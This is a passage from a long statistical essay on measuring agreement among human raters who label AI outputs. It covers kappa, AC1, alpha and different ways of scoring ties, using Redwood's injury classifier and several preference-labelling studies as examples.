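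The 84% may be the wrong prevalence if the team counted a larger batch of rewrites than the one that went into the final test set. In the rewrites used for training and validation, 62% and 67% were injurious, and at those rates the same 10.2% disagreement would give a kappa of nearly 0.8. So kappa could be anywhere from very poor to quite good. The safest reading is that contractors disagreed far more often about adversarial snippets, which is unsurprising because many of these only imply an injury, such as one describing a man "snuggly harnessed in bed" with cords running to a "care mechanism".

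### Agreement on injuries alone

A project that cares about injuries can skip the model of chance and ask how well raters agree on injuries. The usual measure, positive agreement, counts each snippet that both raters called injurious as two matching "Yes" answers and divides by all the "Yes" answers given:

agreement on "Yes" = 2 × (both "Yes") / (2 × (both "Yes") + disputes)

If the auditor decided about half the disputes each way, both contractors said "Yes" to about 2,250 ordinary snippets. Agreement on "Yes" is then 4,500 / 4,891, or 92%, meaning that when one contractor called a snippet injurious, the other did too about 92% of the time. However the auditor ruled, this figure is between 91% and 93%. Agreement on "No", calculated the same way, is 99.8%.

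That is a good result, and far more informative than the overall figure of 99.6%, nearly all of which comes from sentences in which nobody could get hurt. Disputes also look less rare as a share of the snippets that at least one contractor flagged, since about one in seven of those was disputed.

When kappa pools the raters' rates, it equals agreement on "Yes" plus agreement on "No", minus one. For the ordinary snippets that is 0.920 + 0.998 − 1 = 0.918. For the adversarial ones it is 0.94 + 0.68 − 1 = 0.62, which is lower because raters agreed less on which rewrites were *not* injurious. Kappa is therefore low whenever raters agree poorly on either category, however rare that category is. Menzner and Leidner recommend looking at both category figures alongside any single coefficient.

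### What adjudication settles

The classifier's reported miss rate, the share of snippets with the final label "injurious" that it lets through, depends on very few snippets. Ziegler and colleagues tested four versions of the classifier, and each missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious snippets, or about 0.1%. The contractors had disagreed on 391 snippets, more than a hundred times as many as any version missed.

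Most of those disputes presumably don't affect the miss rate. The classifier will often block a sentence that makes one contractor think of an injury, and then the miss count stays the same whatever the auditor decides. But if the auditor wrongly answered "No" to just 1% of the disputed snippets and the classifier let them all through, about four misses would go uncounted, which is more than any version was reported to have.

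The misses involved four different snippets, some of them missed by several versions of the classifier, and most were borderline. The researchers call one clearly injurious because it mentions a new character who died. They think two others probably or arguably qualify, and that the fourth does only "technically". The final classifier missed two snippets. In one, a man is told that he hadn't looked so good last time, which might just mean he was drunk. The other mentions a past life, which implies an earlier death. A slightly more lenient auditor could have counted neither as a miss, giving that classifier a perfect score.

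Adjudication fixes mistakes that only one contractor makes, if the auditor judges well. It cannot reveal mistakes that both make, because the auditor never sees snippets on which the contractors agree. Both contractors answered "No" for about 97,400 ordinary snippets, which the auditor therefore did not review.

The disputed snippets can be used to estimate roughly how many injuries both contractors missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many animals two surveys both missed. Suppose that all 391 disputed snippets were injurious, that each contractor missed half of them, and that their misses were independent. Each contractor would then have missed nearly 9% of all injuries, and both would have missed the same 19 or so. If only half the disputed snippets were injurious, both would have missed about four.

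Subtle injuries are hard for everyone to spot, and the two contractors worked from the same instructions, so they probably missed more of the same injuries than independence would imply. The classifier learned from labels by similar contractors and might well miss the same sentences. If it let through just three of the injuries that both contractors overlooked, the true count of misses would at least double for every version. A small random re-check would not help much, because with 19 hidden injuries among 97,400 snippets, rereading 1,000 snippets would most likely turn up none.

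A miss rate of 0.3% would still be low, so none of this makes the classifier bad. But the claim that all four versions performed about equally well on ordinary text is based on comparing two misses with three, and the labels are not reliable enough to distinguish between those counts.

### Why a skewed category divides statisticians

Injuries were rare in Redwood's ordinary snippets, yet kappa was high. Usually kappa is low when one category is rare, even though raters agree on nearly everything. The physician Alvan Feinstein and the statistician Domenic Cicchetti made this famous in 1990 as the paradox of high agreement with low kappa.

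In the table below, two imaginary raters always disagree on 5% of items, and only the share of "Yes" answers changes.

| Share of "Yes" answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.72 | 0.94 | 75% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.47 | 0.94 | 50% |
| 3% | 95% | 0.14 | 0.95 | 17% |

Critics of kappa read the first three columns of results as showing a statistic that collapses although nothing has gone wrong. Their better argument is that kappa can fall because of the material raters receive, even when their skill is unchanged. If two raters each catch 95% of injuries and wrongly flag 1% of harmless snippets, their kappa is 0.89 when half the snippets are injurious but 0.66 when 2.4% are. A difference in kappa between datasets may therefore reflect how common injuries are in each dataset rather than how well the raters performed.

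Gwet proposed AC1 as the remedy, and it avoids the collapse, rising from 0.89 to 0.98 for the same two raters. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is useful when a project can collect only a few double labels.

Werner Vach and Oke Gerke objected in 2023 that AC1 measures something different from kappa rather than fixing its flaws. Kappa is zero when raters' answers are statistically independent, but Menzner and Leidner explain that AC1 can still be positive if both raters favour the same answer.

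This effect is large at Redwood's prevalence. Two contractors who answered "Yes" at random to 2.4% of snippets, without reading any, would have a kappa of zero and an AC1 of 0.95. Someone who saw only the AC1 would conclude that they were excellent labellers.

The last column of the table shows why kappa falls. At a 3% share of "Yes" answers, the raters agree on "Yes" only 17% of the time, so they seldom flag the same items as harmful. AC1 rises to 0.95 on the same data. The fall in kappa is a useful warning if the labels are meant to find rare harms, but agreement on the absence of harm also has value if they are meant to certify that a batch is clean. Menzner and Leidner compare this to a maintenance engineer's checklist, where nearly every box for a possible defect should stay empty, and the empty boxes are informative provided that the engineer really checked.

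They advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, publishing raw agreement and prevalence with it, and adding a second coefficient as a sensitivity test. Choosing in advance matters because AC1 is almost always the higher of the two on skewed data.

The choice of coefficient makes little difference for forced-choice comparisons, because "A better" and "B better" are about equally common if the project shuffles the order. For the research-report comparisons in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, chance agreement was about one half, so AC1 would be almost the same as the published kappa. The choice matters most for labels such as "harmful", "injurious" or "refused".

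### Skewed labels in 2026 studies

Researchers still often run into this problem. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) asked 46 paid annotators to grade search results. One question was whether a document fully resolved the query with nothing important left to add, and annotators said "yes" 11.8% of the time. On these answers, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

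Kappa and the 11.8% share of "yes" answers imply that raw agreement was about 88%, and that when one annotator considered a document complete, a second agreed about 48% of the time. That is far better than the 12% expected by chance, but one person's answer would still be a poor basis for picking out complete documents. Readers can work this out because Schmidt and colleagues published kappa and the share of "yes" answers alongside AC1, which does not show it on its own.

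The multilingual safety study Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, report is closer to Redwood's subject. The researchers ran 363 adversarial prompts through four AI models in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. A panel of nine native speakers for each language rated how harmful the responses were on a five-point scale. Overall, raw agreement was 65.7%, alpha was 0.533, and AC2 was 0.874. AC2 is a relative of AC1 for graded scales that gives partial credit for near misses. (The main text prints the AC2 as 0.974, which is higher than the figure for any of the four models and is presumably a misprint.)

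The two coefficients disagree about which model's responses the panels rated most consistently:

| Model | Ratings above "not at all harmful" | Raw agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 83.4% | 0.439 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7% | 77.5% | 0.304 | 0.953 |
| Qwen Omni | 33.4% | 49.6% | 0.596 | 0.713 |
| Pixtral Large | 41.2% | 52.2% | 0.458 | 0.738 |

Raters' reliability was highest on Qwen Omni when measured by alpha, although they gave the same rating less than half the time. It was highest on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when measured by AC2. Qwen Omni's responses varied more in harmfulness, so raters had real differences to detect, and to some extent they did. Most of Claude's responses were harmless, so raters had few chances to disagree or to show that they could recognise harm.

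Ford and colleagues attribute the low overall alpha to the skew towards harmless responses and not to genuine disagreement, but the skew can't be the whole explanation. Harmless ratings dominated in both panels, yet alpha was 0.785 within the English panel and 0.670 within the Spanish panel. It dropped to 0.533 only when the researchers combined the two. The models had answered each prompt separately in each language, so the combined figure probably mixes disagreement between raters with real differences between the responses. The panel figures are therefore the better guide to how consistent the raters were.

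Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) interpret the same pattern in the opposite way. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, they used six language models as safety judges of responses in English and in five translations, and measured whether each model gave the same verdict across languages. When judging whether a response was a refusal, two of the models gave the same verdict across languages 99.89% of the time on questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, with an alpha of 0.00. The researchers conclude that this raw agreement is high because refusals were rare, not because the judges were reliable.

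A third judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had almost the same raw agreement on those questions, 99.88%, but an alpha of 0.86. The most likely explanation is that it identified a few refusals consistently across languages, while the other two judges gave stray "yes" answers that they didn't repeat in other languages. Unlike raw agreement, alpha distinguishes these cases. However, the difference in alpha depends on a handful of responses, and there were almost no refusals to identify, so an alpha of zero here is weak evidence that a judge is bad at identifying them.

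The coefficients can fail completely in very small samples. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of 89 models, had two raters score a sample of the models on various attributes. The raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the review lists kappa as 0.00 for both. The first value is correct if one rater gave every model the same score. The second cannot be literally correct, because perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 unless every score is identical. In that case expected agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero, so the reported zero is presumably what the software prints when kappa is undefined.

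A similar difficulty arises on graded scales when the scores bunch together. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two raters scored the coherence of the models' written justifications. Their scores differed by less than half a point on average, and 92% of the pairs were within one point, yet alpha was −0.043. Alpha compares the differences between raters with the differences between items, and these items all had similar scores. The ratings may support the claim that the justifications were about equally coherent, but they would be useless for ranking the justifications.

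### Verbal benchmarks

Many papers translate their coefficient into a word. The words usually come from a 1977 article by the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who proposed these bands for kappa:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. James notes that other researchers find fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks, and he describes one proposal to replace them with benchmarks based on replication.

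Applying Landis and Koch's bands to AC1 is worse than arbitrary, because AC1 and kappa have different zeros. On Redwood's ordinary snippets, the raters who never read the text would have an AC1 of 0.95 and count as "almost perfect". Researchers use the bands this way anyway, for example in *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models locate events in video. A second annotator repeated the benchmark's quality-control decisions. Most decisions were "acceptable", so the researchers chose AC1 over kappa, citing Feinstein and Cicchetti. They then used the bands to describe the result as "substantial to near-perfect".

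For surgical videos, the weakest of the five domains, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782, which falls in the "substantial" band. If annotators could only accept or reject, these figures imply a kappa of around 0.2, on the border between "slight" and "fair". They also imply that when one annotator rejected an item, the other did so only about a third of the time. That is a serious weakness in a quality check meant to find bad items, and readers would not learn of it from the label "substantial".

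Even among kappas, the same band can cover very different rates of disagreement. The research-report experts' kappa of 0.428 counts as "moderate", and pairs of them disagreed on 29% of comparisons. At Redwood's prevalence, raters with the same kappa would disagree on fewer than 3% of snippets. A developer would want to respond to these two cases quite differently.

A cut-off for kappa is more useful if it is based on how the labels will be used. Redwood's kappa of 0.92 is in the top band. Labels that consistent are more than good enough to train a classifier or to estimate that about 2.4% of completions are injurious, but not to confirm a miss rate of 0.1%, because when one contractor answered "Yes", the other disagreed about 8% of the time.

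## How "equally good" and "equally bad" answers change the disagreement count

In four of the five disagreements in Redwood's spot check, one side called a tie and the other preferred one completion, so neither side picked the completion the other thought worse. The number of disagreements could be five, three, or at most one, depending on how a project scores ties.

### Three scoring rules

| Rule | What it assumes a tie means | Score for a tie against a decisive answer | Redwood's total |
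|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | The completions are equally good | 1 | 5 |
| Half count | The difference is too small to see | ½ | 3 |
| Reversal count | The rater declines to choose | 0 | At most 1 |

The strict count treats "no difference" as a claim that contradicts "A is better". The half count places a tie midway between the two preferences, so a tie and a preference for A differ half as much as opposite preferences do. The reversal count treats a tie as an abstention, so only opposite preferences count as disagreement.

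A rater may mark two answers as equal because they are identical, as two refusals can be, or because they differ too little to notice, as two similar story sentences might. She may also do it because she has run out of patience, for example with two long answers about tax law that may differ a great deal. Raters don't normally explain which reason they had, and the same person can have all three in one afternoon.

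The reply by dmz does not describe the fifth disagreement, which may not have been a reversal. Redwood's form had two kinds of tie, so one side may have answered "equally good" and the other "equally bad". On a form with a single tie option, those answers would have counted as an agreement, and the totals would be four, two and zero.

The right rule depends on how the project uses the answers. Redwood's win rate counts a tie as half a win, so mistaking a tie for a preference shifts the score by half a win, and reversing a preference shifts it by a whole win. The half count measures the size of these shifts. Even if all five errors had favoured the same side, they would have moved the win rate on 100 comparisons by only three percentage points.

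The reversal count is the most relevant one for a developer who discards ties and trains a reward model on the rest. A mistaken tie removes one training example, but a reversal trains the model to prefer the wrong answer. The reversal count is also the easiest to read too much into. By the 95% Wilson interval, one reversal in 100 is compatible with an underlying rate from 0.2% to 5.4%, and zero reversals would be compatible with a rate as high as 3.7%.

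Ties also change the denominator, because two people can only reverse each other when neither calls a tie. That was true of at most 96 of Redwood's 100 comparisons. The number would be smaller if staff and contractors agreed on some ties, but Redwood did not publish how often they did.

### Raters who differ only in how often they declare ties

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons. The first never calls a tie and prefers A in half of them. The second calls a tie on 25 and otherwise gives the same answers as the first. They never contradict each other about which completion is better, yet their raw agreement is 75%. If the second rater's ties are split evenly between comparisons where the first chose A and those where the first chose B, unweighted kappa is 0.60, which Landis and Koch would call "moderate".

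Raw agreement between two raters cannot exceed 100% minus the difference between their tie rates, however carefully they judge each pair. If one rater declares ties on 5% of pairs and the other on 20%, they can agree on at most 85% of pairs.

Differences this large occur in practice. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting compare pairs of pictures on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The specialists could choose either painting or a tie, and their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. They worked in three panels of five, and each panel judged a different category of painting, so the specialists with the lowest and highest tie rates may not have judged the same pairs. If they had, they could have agreed on at most 74.3% of them.

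Specialists who declared more ties also agreed less with their panel's consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. That is plausible, but a rater whose tie rate is far from her colleagues' will tend to agree with them less even if her ties are correct.

In the same dataset, some of these disagreements matter little once many answers are combined. The five specialists agreed only modestly on individual pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters, was 0.373, and all five gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs. But when the researchers turned each specialist's answers into a ranking of 50 paintings, the rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's W of 0.795, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Combining answers averages out many kinds of noise, so ties account for only part of the difference.

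Instructions like Redwood's, which tell raters to declare a tie only when truly undecided, can lower tie rates without making them equal. They also work poorly when both completions are wrong in different ways, because a rater who thinks neither deserves to win has a good reason to declare a tie anyway.

### Agreement with ties counted and with ties dropped

Researchers often report agreement twice, once on all comparisons and once without ties. Agreement is nearly always higher without ties, partly because removing them raises chance agreement from one third to one half if raters use all the answers equally often.

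*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for a test of how well AI models judge web applications. The pairs of applications came from a public site where users vote on which of two is better, and two experts judged 100 of these pairs again. In a second round, the annotators judged 50 pairs using a rubric that broke each request into yes/no tests. The chance-corrected values below are calculated from the published percentages, with chance levels of one third and one half.

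| Who is compared | Raw, ties counted | Corrected | Raw, ties dropped | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 0.475 | 91.3% | 0.826 |
| Experts and original users, no rubric | 53.0% | 0.295 | 77.4% | 0.548 |
| Two annotators, with rubric | 92.0% | 0.880 | 95.5% | 0.910 |

Without a rubric, dropping ties raises the experts' raw agreement by 26 points. The change in chance level explains some of that increase, but chance-corrected agreement also rises, from 0.475 to 0.826. The remaining pairs are easier ones, on which both experts saw a clear winner.

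We can roughly estimate the number of reversals from the percentages. The experts disagreed on 35 of the 100 pairs. If the 91.3% figure covers the pairs on which both were decisive, it is consistent only with two, four or six reversals. In that case, at least 29 of the 35 disagreements were between a tie and a preference. Redwood's spot check had the same pattern on a smaller scale.

The rubric raised agreement by 27 points with ties counted, but by only four with ties dropped. It therefore mostly reduced disagreement about when to declare a tie. The experts already agreed on the winner when both chose one. The two rounds used different numbers of pairs, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the difference between them is large.

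Li and colleagues compare their results with the 63% agreement reported for MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published in 2023. MT-Bench's raters could declare ties, so chance agreement was about one third and agreement corrected for chance was about 0.45. On a forced-choice form, the same 63% would give a corrected value of 0.26. Corrected for chance, 63% agreement with three possible answers is about equal to 72% with two.

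The annotators who produced *WebDevJudge*'s final labels used a rubric, and their agreement on a sample was 89.7%, far higher than that of MT-Bench's raters. Without a rubric, *WebDevJudge*'s experts agreed on 65.0% of pairs, hardly more than MT-Bench's raters did, so the improvement is probably due more to the rubric than to the raters or the task.

Ties also affect how well an AI judge appears to match people. In the finished dataset, 109 of the 654 labels are ties, so an AI judge that never declared a tie could match at most 83.3% of the labels. The best model that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1, matched 70.3%, compared with 84.6% for a human judge. They write that ties were especially hard for the models. Reporting missed ties separately from wrong winners would show how often a model makes each kind of error.

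The one-third chance level is an approximation. Ties make up 16.7% of the final labels, and two raters who answered at random in the same proportions as those labels would agree 37.5% of the time, not 33.3%. It is better to calculate chance agreement from the answers raters gave, as kappa does, and to use one third only if those answers are unavailable.

### Where ties occur

Annotators who chose ties out of boredom or confusion would do so regardless of the size of the difference between the two responses, whereas annotators who chose them because they couldn't see a difference would do so mostly when it was small.

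The best evidence for the second explanation comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. For the median pair, 11.4% of votes were ties. Among closely matched pairs, in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%. Across all pairs, ties tended to be more common when the winner's margin was smaller (correlation −0.575).

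This supports the half count over the other two rules, but not conclusively. Lee measured pairs of models, not pairs of completions, and two models that win equally often can still produce very different answers to a given prompt. Users also declared some ties even when one model was clearly better.

Lee discards ties in his main analysis and then tests what happens if he keeps them. He looks at the margin, which is the distance between a model's share of votes and 50%, and takes the tenth percentile, where the models are close. The margin there is 13.3 points without ties, 10.5 points if each tie is half a vote for each side, and 9.3 points if every tie goes against the same model. By his calculation, detecting the difference 90% of the time would take 186, 300 and 385 judgments respectively. (His main results give a smaller margin at this percentile, 8.2 points, so the changes are more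 informative than the levels.)

The increase from 186 to 300 overstates how many more judgments are needed when ties count as half-votes. It matches a formula that treats every judgment as a win or a loss, but scores that include halves vary less, just as Redwood's automatic ties narrowed its margin of error. Allowing for this, the half-vote rule would need about 235 judgments, of which roughly 186 would be decisive. Counting ties adds little information about which model is better, but it does not remove the information in the other votes.

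Counting each tie as half a vote for each model shrinks the reported difference. If a share t of the votes are ties, the overall margin is (1 − t) times the margin among decisive votes. A model that wins 60% of decisive votes wins 58% overall if 20% of votes are ties, and 55% if half of them are. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the tie rate, since 55% may mean a slight preference with few ties or a stronger one with many.

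### Two kinds of tie on a safety scale

If one annotator answers "equally good" and another answers "equally bad", they agree that neither completion is better but disagree about whether the completions are acceptable.

Two completions might both tell a user to take six paracetamol tablets at once. A rater who doesn't know the safe limit might think they are equally good, while a rater who knows it thinks they are equally bad. If the form has only one tie option, or if the analyst merges "equally good" and "equally bad" answers, the two raters are counted as agreeing, and the data don't show that one of them thought both completions were dangerous.

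A distance between answers, such as the one in the half count, cannot fix this on its own, because the distance between "equally good" and "equally bad" should be zero on a scale of preference and as large as possible on a scale of safety. A project measuring both has to calculate agreement twice. For preference, it can merge the two kinds of tie. For safety, it can compare how often raters answered "equally bad", though decisive answers don't show whether the preferred completion was safe.

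Separating "equally good" from "equally bad" ties creates a new difficulty, which Li and colleagues found in the original user votes. The site offered an option for ties in which both applications were bad, but users had no common standard for "bad". Some might choose it whenever both applications had faults, even if one was clearly better. Such a vote records only that the user found both applications unacceptable and leaves out which one they preferred.

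The cleanest solution is to ask about preference and acceptability separately. The rater first says which completion is better, or that neither is, and then marks each one as acceptable or not. This takes longer, but it lets a rater report that A is better and that both are dangerous, which no single answer on the four-option form can express. Developers can also see which preferred completions are unacceptable and should not be used as examples of good behaviour.

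Merging "equally good" and "equally bad" answers is harmless if the only question is which model people prefer. Lee also analysed BigCodeArena, a site where users compare programs written by two models and can vote "Tie" or "Both Bad", and discarded both kinds of vote. A safety team that did the same would lose the votes that most clearly show that both models failed.

### Weighted kappa with the tie as midpoint

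Unweighted kappa follows the strict count, so it penalises a tie against a preference as heavily as a reversal. Weighted kappa lets the analyst set the penalties:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

For comparisons between two responses, A and B, the natural disagreement weights are 0 if two raters give the same label, ½ if only one declares a tie, and 1 if they prefer opposite responses. Expected disagreement is calculated from each rater's own rates of choosing A, tie and B, as in ordinary kappa.

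Here are two imaginary raters who have judged 100 comparisons:

| | Rater 2: A better | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A better | 33 | 9 | 3 | 45 |
| Rater 1: tie | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Rater 1: B better | 3 | 9 | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

The two raters give the same answer on 33 + 2 + 33 = 68 comparisons. One declares a tie and the other a preference on 9 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 26. The remaining six are reversals, where the raters prefer opposite responses. The observed weighted disagreement is 26 × ½ + 6 = 19.

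If the raters had kept their totals but answered at random, they would both have preferred A on 45 × 40 / 100 = 18 comparisons and both preferred B on another 18. They would both have called a tie on 10 × 20 / 100 = 2, for a total of 38 agreements. They would have preferred opposite answers on 36 comparisons, and one would have called a tie while the other stated a preference on the remaining 26. The expected weighted disagreement is 26 × ½ + 36 = 49, and weighted kappa is 1 − 19/49 = 0.61.

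These are the results under other rules:

| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: a tie is a separate answer | 68% | 0.48 |
| Weighted, with a penalty of ½ | – | 0.61 |
| Weighted, with a penalty of ¼ | – | 0.71 |
| Dropped: only pairs on which both were decisive | 91.7% | 0.83 |

Squaring the distance between answers, a common option in statistical software, gives a penalty of ¼. If a paper reports "weighted kappa" without stating the weights, readers have to guess between 0.61 and 0.71.

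Weighted kappa also doesn't show that the raters in this table agree well on which completion is better but only at chance level on which pairs are ties. In 26 cases one rater chose a tie and the other a preference, and in two cases both chose a tie. Both counts are exactly what chance predicts. To check for this, the analyst can merge "A better" and "B better" into a single answer, "decisive", and calculate ordinary kappa for tie against decisive, which is zero here.

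The project can trust these raters' preferences, but that zero means one rater's tie is no evidence that another would find the pair close. Combining several raters' answers on each pair would therefore be safer than training on a single rater's ties.

Redwood's spot check can't yield a weighted kappa. The half count of three in 100 gives only the numerator, and the denominator depends on how often each side chose A, B and a tie.

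### Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Kappa measures agreement between two raters. A project that trains or ranks models on labels that include ties also needs a formula for the probability of a tie. The usual reward-model formula doesn't allow for ties, because the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B add up to 100%.

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed a remedy in 1967, and Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, adapted it to language models. It adds a threshold, α. If d is the score of completion A minus the score of B, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before, then:

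P(A better) = σ(d − α)

P(B better) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A better) − P(B better)

The threshold lowers the probability of preferring either answer and assigns the remaining probability to ties. If α is zero, ties disappear and the model reduces to the original formula. The model fits the idea that raters declare a tie when they can't see enough of a difference.

Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, gives the tie a weight of its own, ν, which competes with the two preferences:

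P(A better) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + ν + e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + ν + e^(−d/2))

In both models, ties are most common when the two completions have equal scores and become rarer as the difference between the scores grows. The table uses α = 0.405 and ν = 0.5 so that both models predict 20% ties at equal scores.

| Lead of A over B | Ties, Rao–Kupper | A's share of decisive answers | Ties, Davidson | A's share of decisive answers |
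|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 76.6% | 18.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 90.9% | 13.9% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 96.7% | 9.6% | 95.3% |

Davidson's model predicts the same shares of decisive answers as the usual formula, such as 73.1% for a lead of one point. Under this model, a developer who drops ties loses some data but does not distort the scores. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties removes more of the close calls, which makes the remaining raters look more certain than they otherwise would. A reward model trained on those answers would overestimate the gap. Whether it is safe to drop ties therefore depends on why raters declare them, and the best test is to fit both models and see which predicts the tie rates better.

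The choice makes little difference if other evidence anchors the scores. Zhao and colleagues scored the paintings with both Davidson's model and Elo, the chess rating system, and anchored both to a set of paintings whose absolute ratings the specialists agreed on. The two methods made the same decision on 98.5% of pairs. Without the anchors, the average gap between their scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 on a five-point scale.

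Guo and colleagues added the Rao–Kupper threshold to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO requires a winner for every pair. One widely used dataset includes a pair of correct answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois and marks one as preferred, even though GPT-4 had scored both 8.5. DPO would therefore train a model to favour the preferred answer's wording.

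In the modified method, a tie pulls the two scores together, or changes nothing if they are already equal. A decisive answer pushes the winner further ahead than ordinary DPO would, because its lead has to exceed the threshold. Guo and colleagues trained two small models on sets of 20,000 comparisons, of which up to 30% were ties, and report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 supplied the scores, and a tie meant two equal scores. Human ties may be less useful for training because they mix indifference, fatigue and "both are terrible".

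Neither formula allows for raters who differ in how readily they declare ties. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines a Davidson-type model with a separate three-by-three table for each rater. The table estimates how often that rater answers A, tie or B when the underlying verdict is A, tie or B. A rater who never declares ties would have only zeros in the tie column, and the model could then give less weight to her preferences on close pairs.

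Estimating these tables requires many overlapping labels. Zhang and colleagues recovered them well from 1,000 simulated comparisons, for which they knew the correct values, but they warn that real datasets often have only a handful of labels per item. The method also assumes that raters are usually right. For a project with two labels on each of a few hundred comparisons, it is more realistic to report a weighted kappa and each rater's tie rate.

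### Forced choice

A form with no tie option avoids all of these problems. Raters can't differ in their tie rates, chance agreement is about one half, and every disagreement is a reversal. But raters who see no difference have to guess.

In the earlier example, one rater never declares ties, and her colleague declares them on 25 of 100 pairs but agrees with her on the other 75. If the colleague has to choose at random on those 25, she will match the first rater on about half of them, and agreement will rise from 75% to about 87.5%. But if two raters agree on all 100 pairs, including 20 ties, making them both choose at random on the ties will lower their agreement to about 90%, with about ten reversals that reflect no difference of opinion. Removing the tie option can therefore raise or lower measured agreement among the same raters, depending on whether they agreed about the ties.

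Treating each tie as a coin flip is another justification for the half count. If the rater who declared a tie in each of Redwood's four tie-against-preference disagreements had flipped a coin instead, about two would have become agreements. The other two and the undescribed fifth disagreement give an expected total of three, the same as the half count. The two methods differ when both raters declare a tie, because the half count scores that as full agreement, while two coin flips would match only half the time.

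One argument for forced choice is that guesses are often better than chance, so allowing ties discards useful information. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) recommends forced choice for studies of image quality. In its 10,000 simulated experiments, observers declared "no preference" whenever the difference fell below a personal threshold. On average, the threshold was a difference at which about 68% of observers would have picked the better image if forced to choose.

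In the simulation, scoring ties as half-votes narrowed the confidence intervals but consistently underestimated the differences between images, by enough to cancel out the gain in precision. Redwood scored ties in the same way when calculating its win rate. If contractors declared ties where they would have guessed slightly in favour of the unfiltered completion, the 49.4% win rate would understate the loss of quality.

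The simulation partly assumes its conclusion, because its observers always had at least a faint preference. Raters of language-model outputs may have none, or may be indifferent because different considerations favor different outputs. The image researchers also averaged many observers' answers to place images on a scale, so wrong guesses mostly cancelled out. Safety projects often have only one label per comparison, so no second answer can offset a wrong guess.

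Forced choice also makes it impossible to tell how common ties would have been, as Zhang and colleagues prove. If 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B, every rater may have a preference, or half may be indifferent. In the second case, 30% prefer A, 20% prefer B, and the indifferent half splits 60 to 40 when forced to choose. Both cases produce the same answers, so collecting more of them won't help. In their simulation, the estimated share of ties was still about ten percentage points too low after 1,000 forced-choice comparisons, but the error disappeared when raters could declare ties.

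Forcing annotators to choose removes the answer "equally bad", which is the most serious loss for a safety project. A project that only needs to know which of two models people prefer on average can reasonably force a choice, provided it collects enough votes. A project that will train on individual labels, or look through them for harm, needs the tie option and a separate question about whether each completion is acceptable.

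Staff on a project that keeps ties can test how raters use them. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that correcting the underestimate requires knowing how often observers declare "no preference" when there is no difference, which means showing them some identical pairs. For text, staff could include a few pairs of identical completions. A rater who prefers one of them is either guessing or not reading, and her preferences on other close pairs deserve less weight.

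## Agreement among OpenAI's and Anthropic's preference raters

Unlike Redwood, OpenAI and Anthropic published agreement rates for their preference comparisons. Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's project, knew the practice well from his earlier work on two of the OpenAI papers. Except for a lower figure from 2019, the published rates range from 63% to 77%, far below the 95% of contractors' answers that Redwood's staff accepted in their spot check.

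### The early figures

Agreement was low in OpenAI's first attempt, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Raters picked the best of four completions and matched the researchers' choice only about 40% of the time. Chance agreement with four options is 25%, so this is equivalent to about 60% agreement with two options. The raters liked summaries that copied whole sentences from the original text, but the researchers did not.

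In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid raters to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the raters on comparisons the researchers had already judged, and kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Raters first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post, then used a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better.

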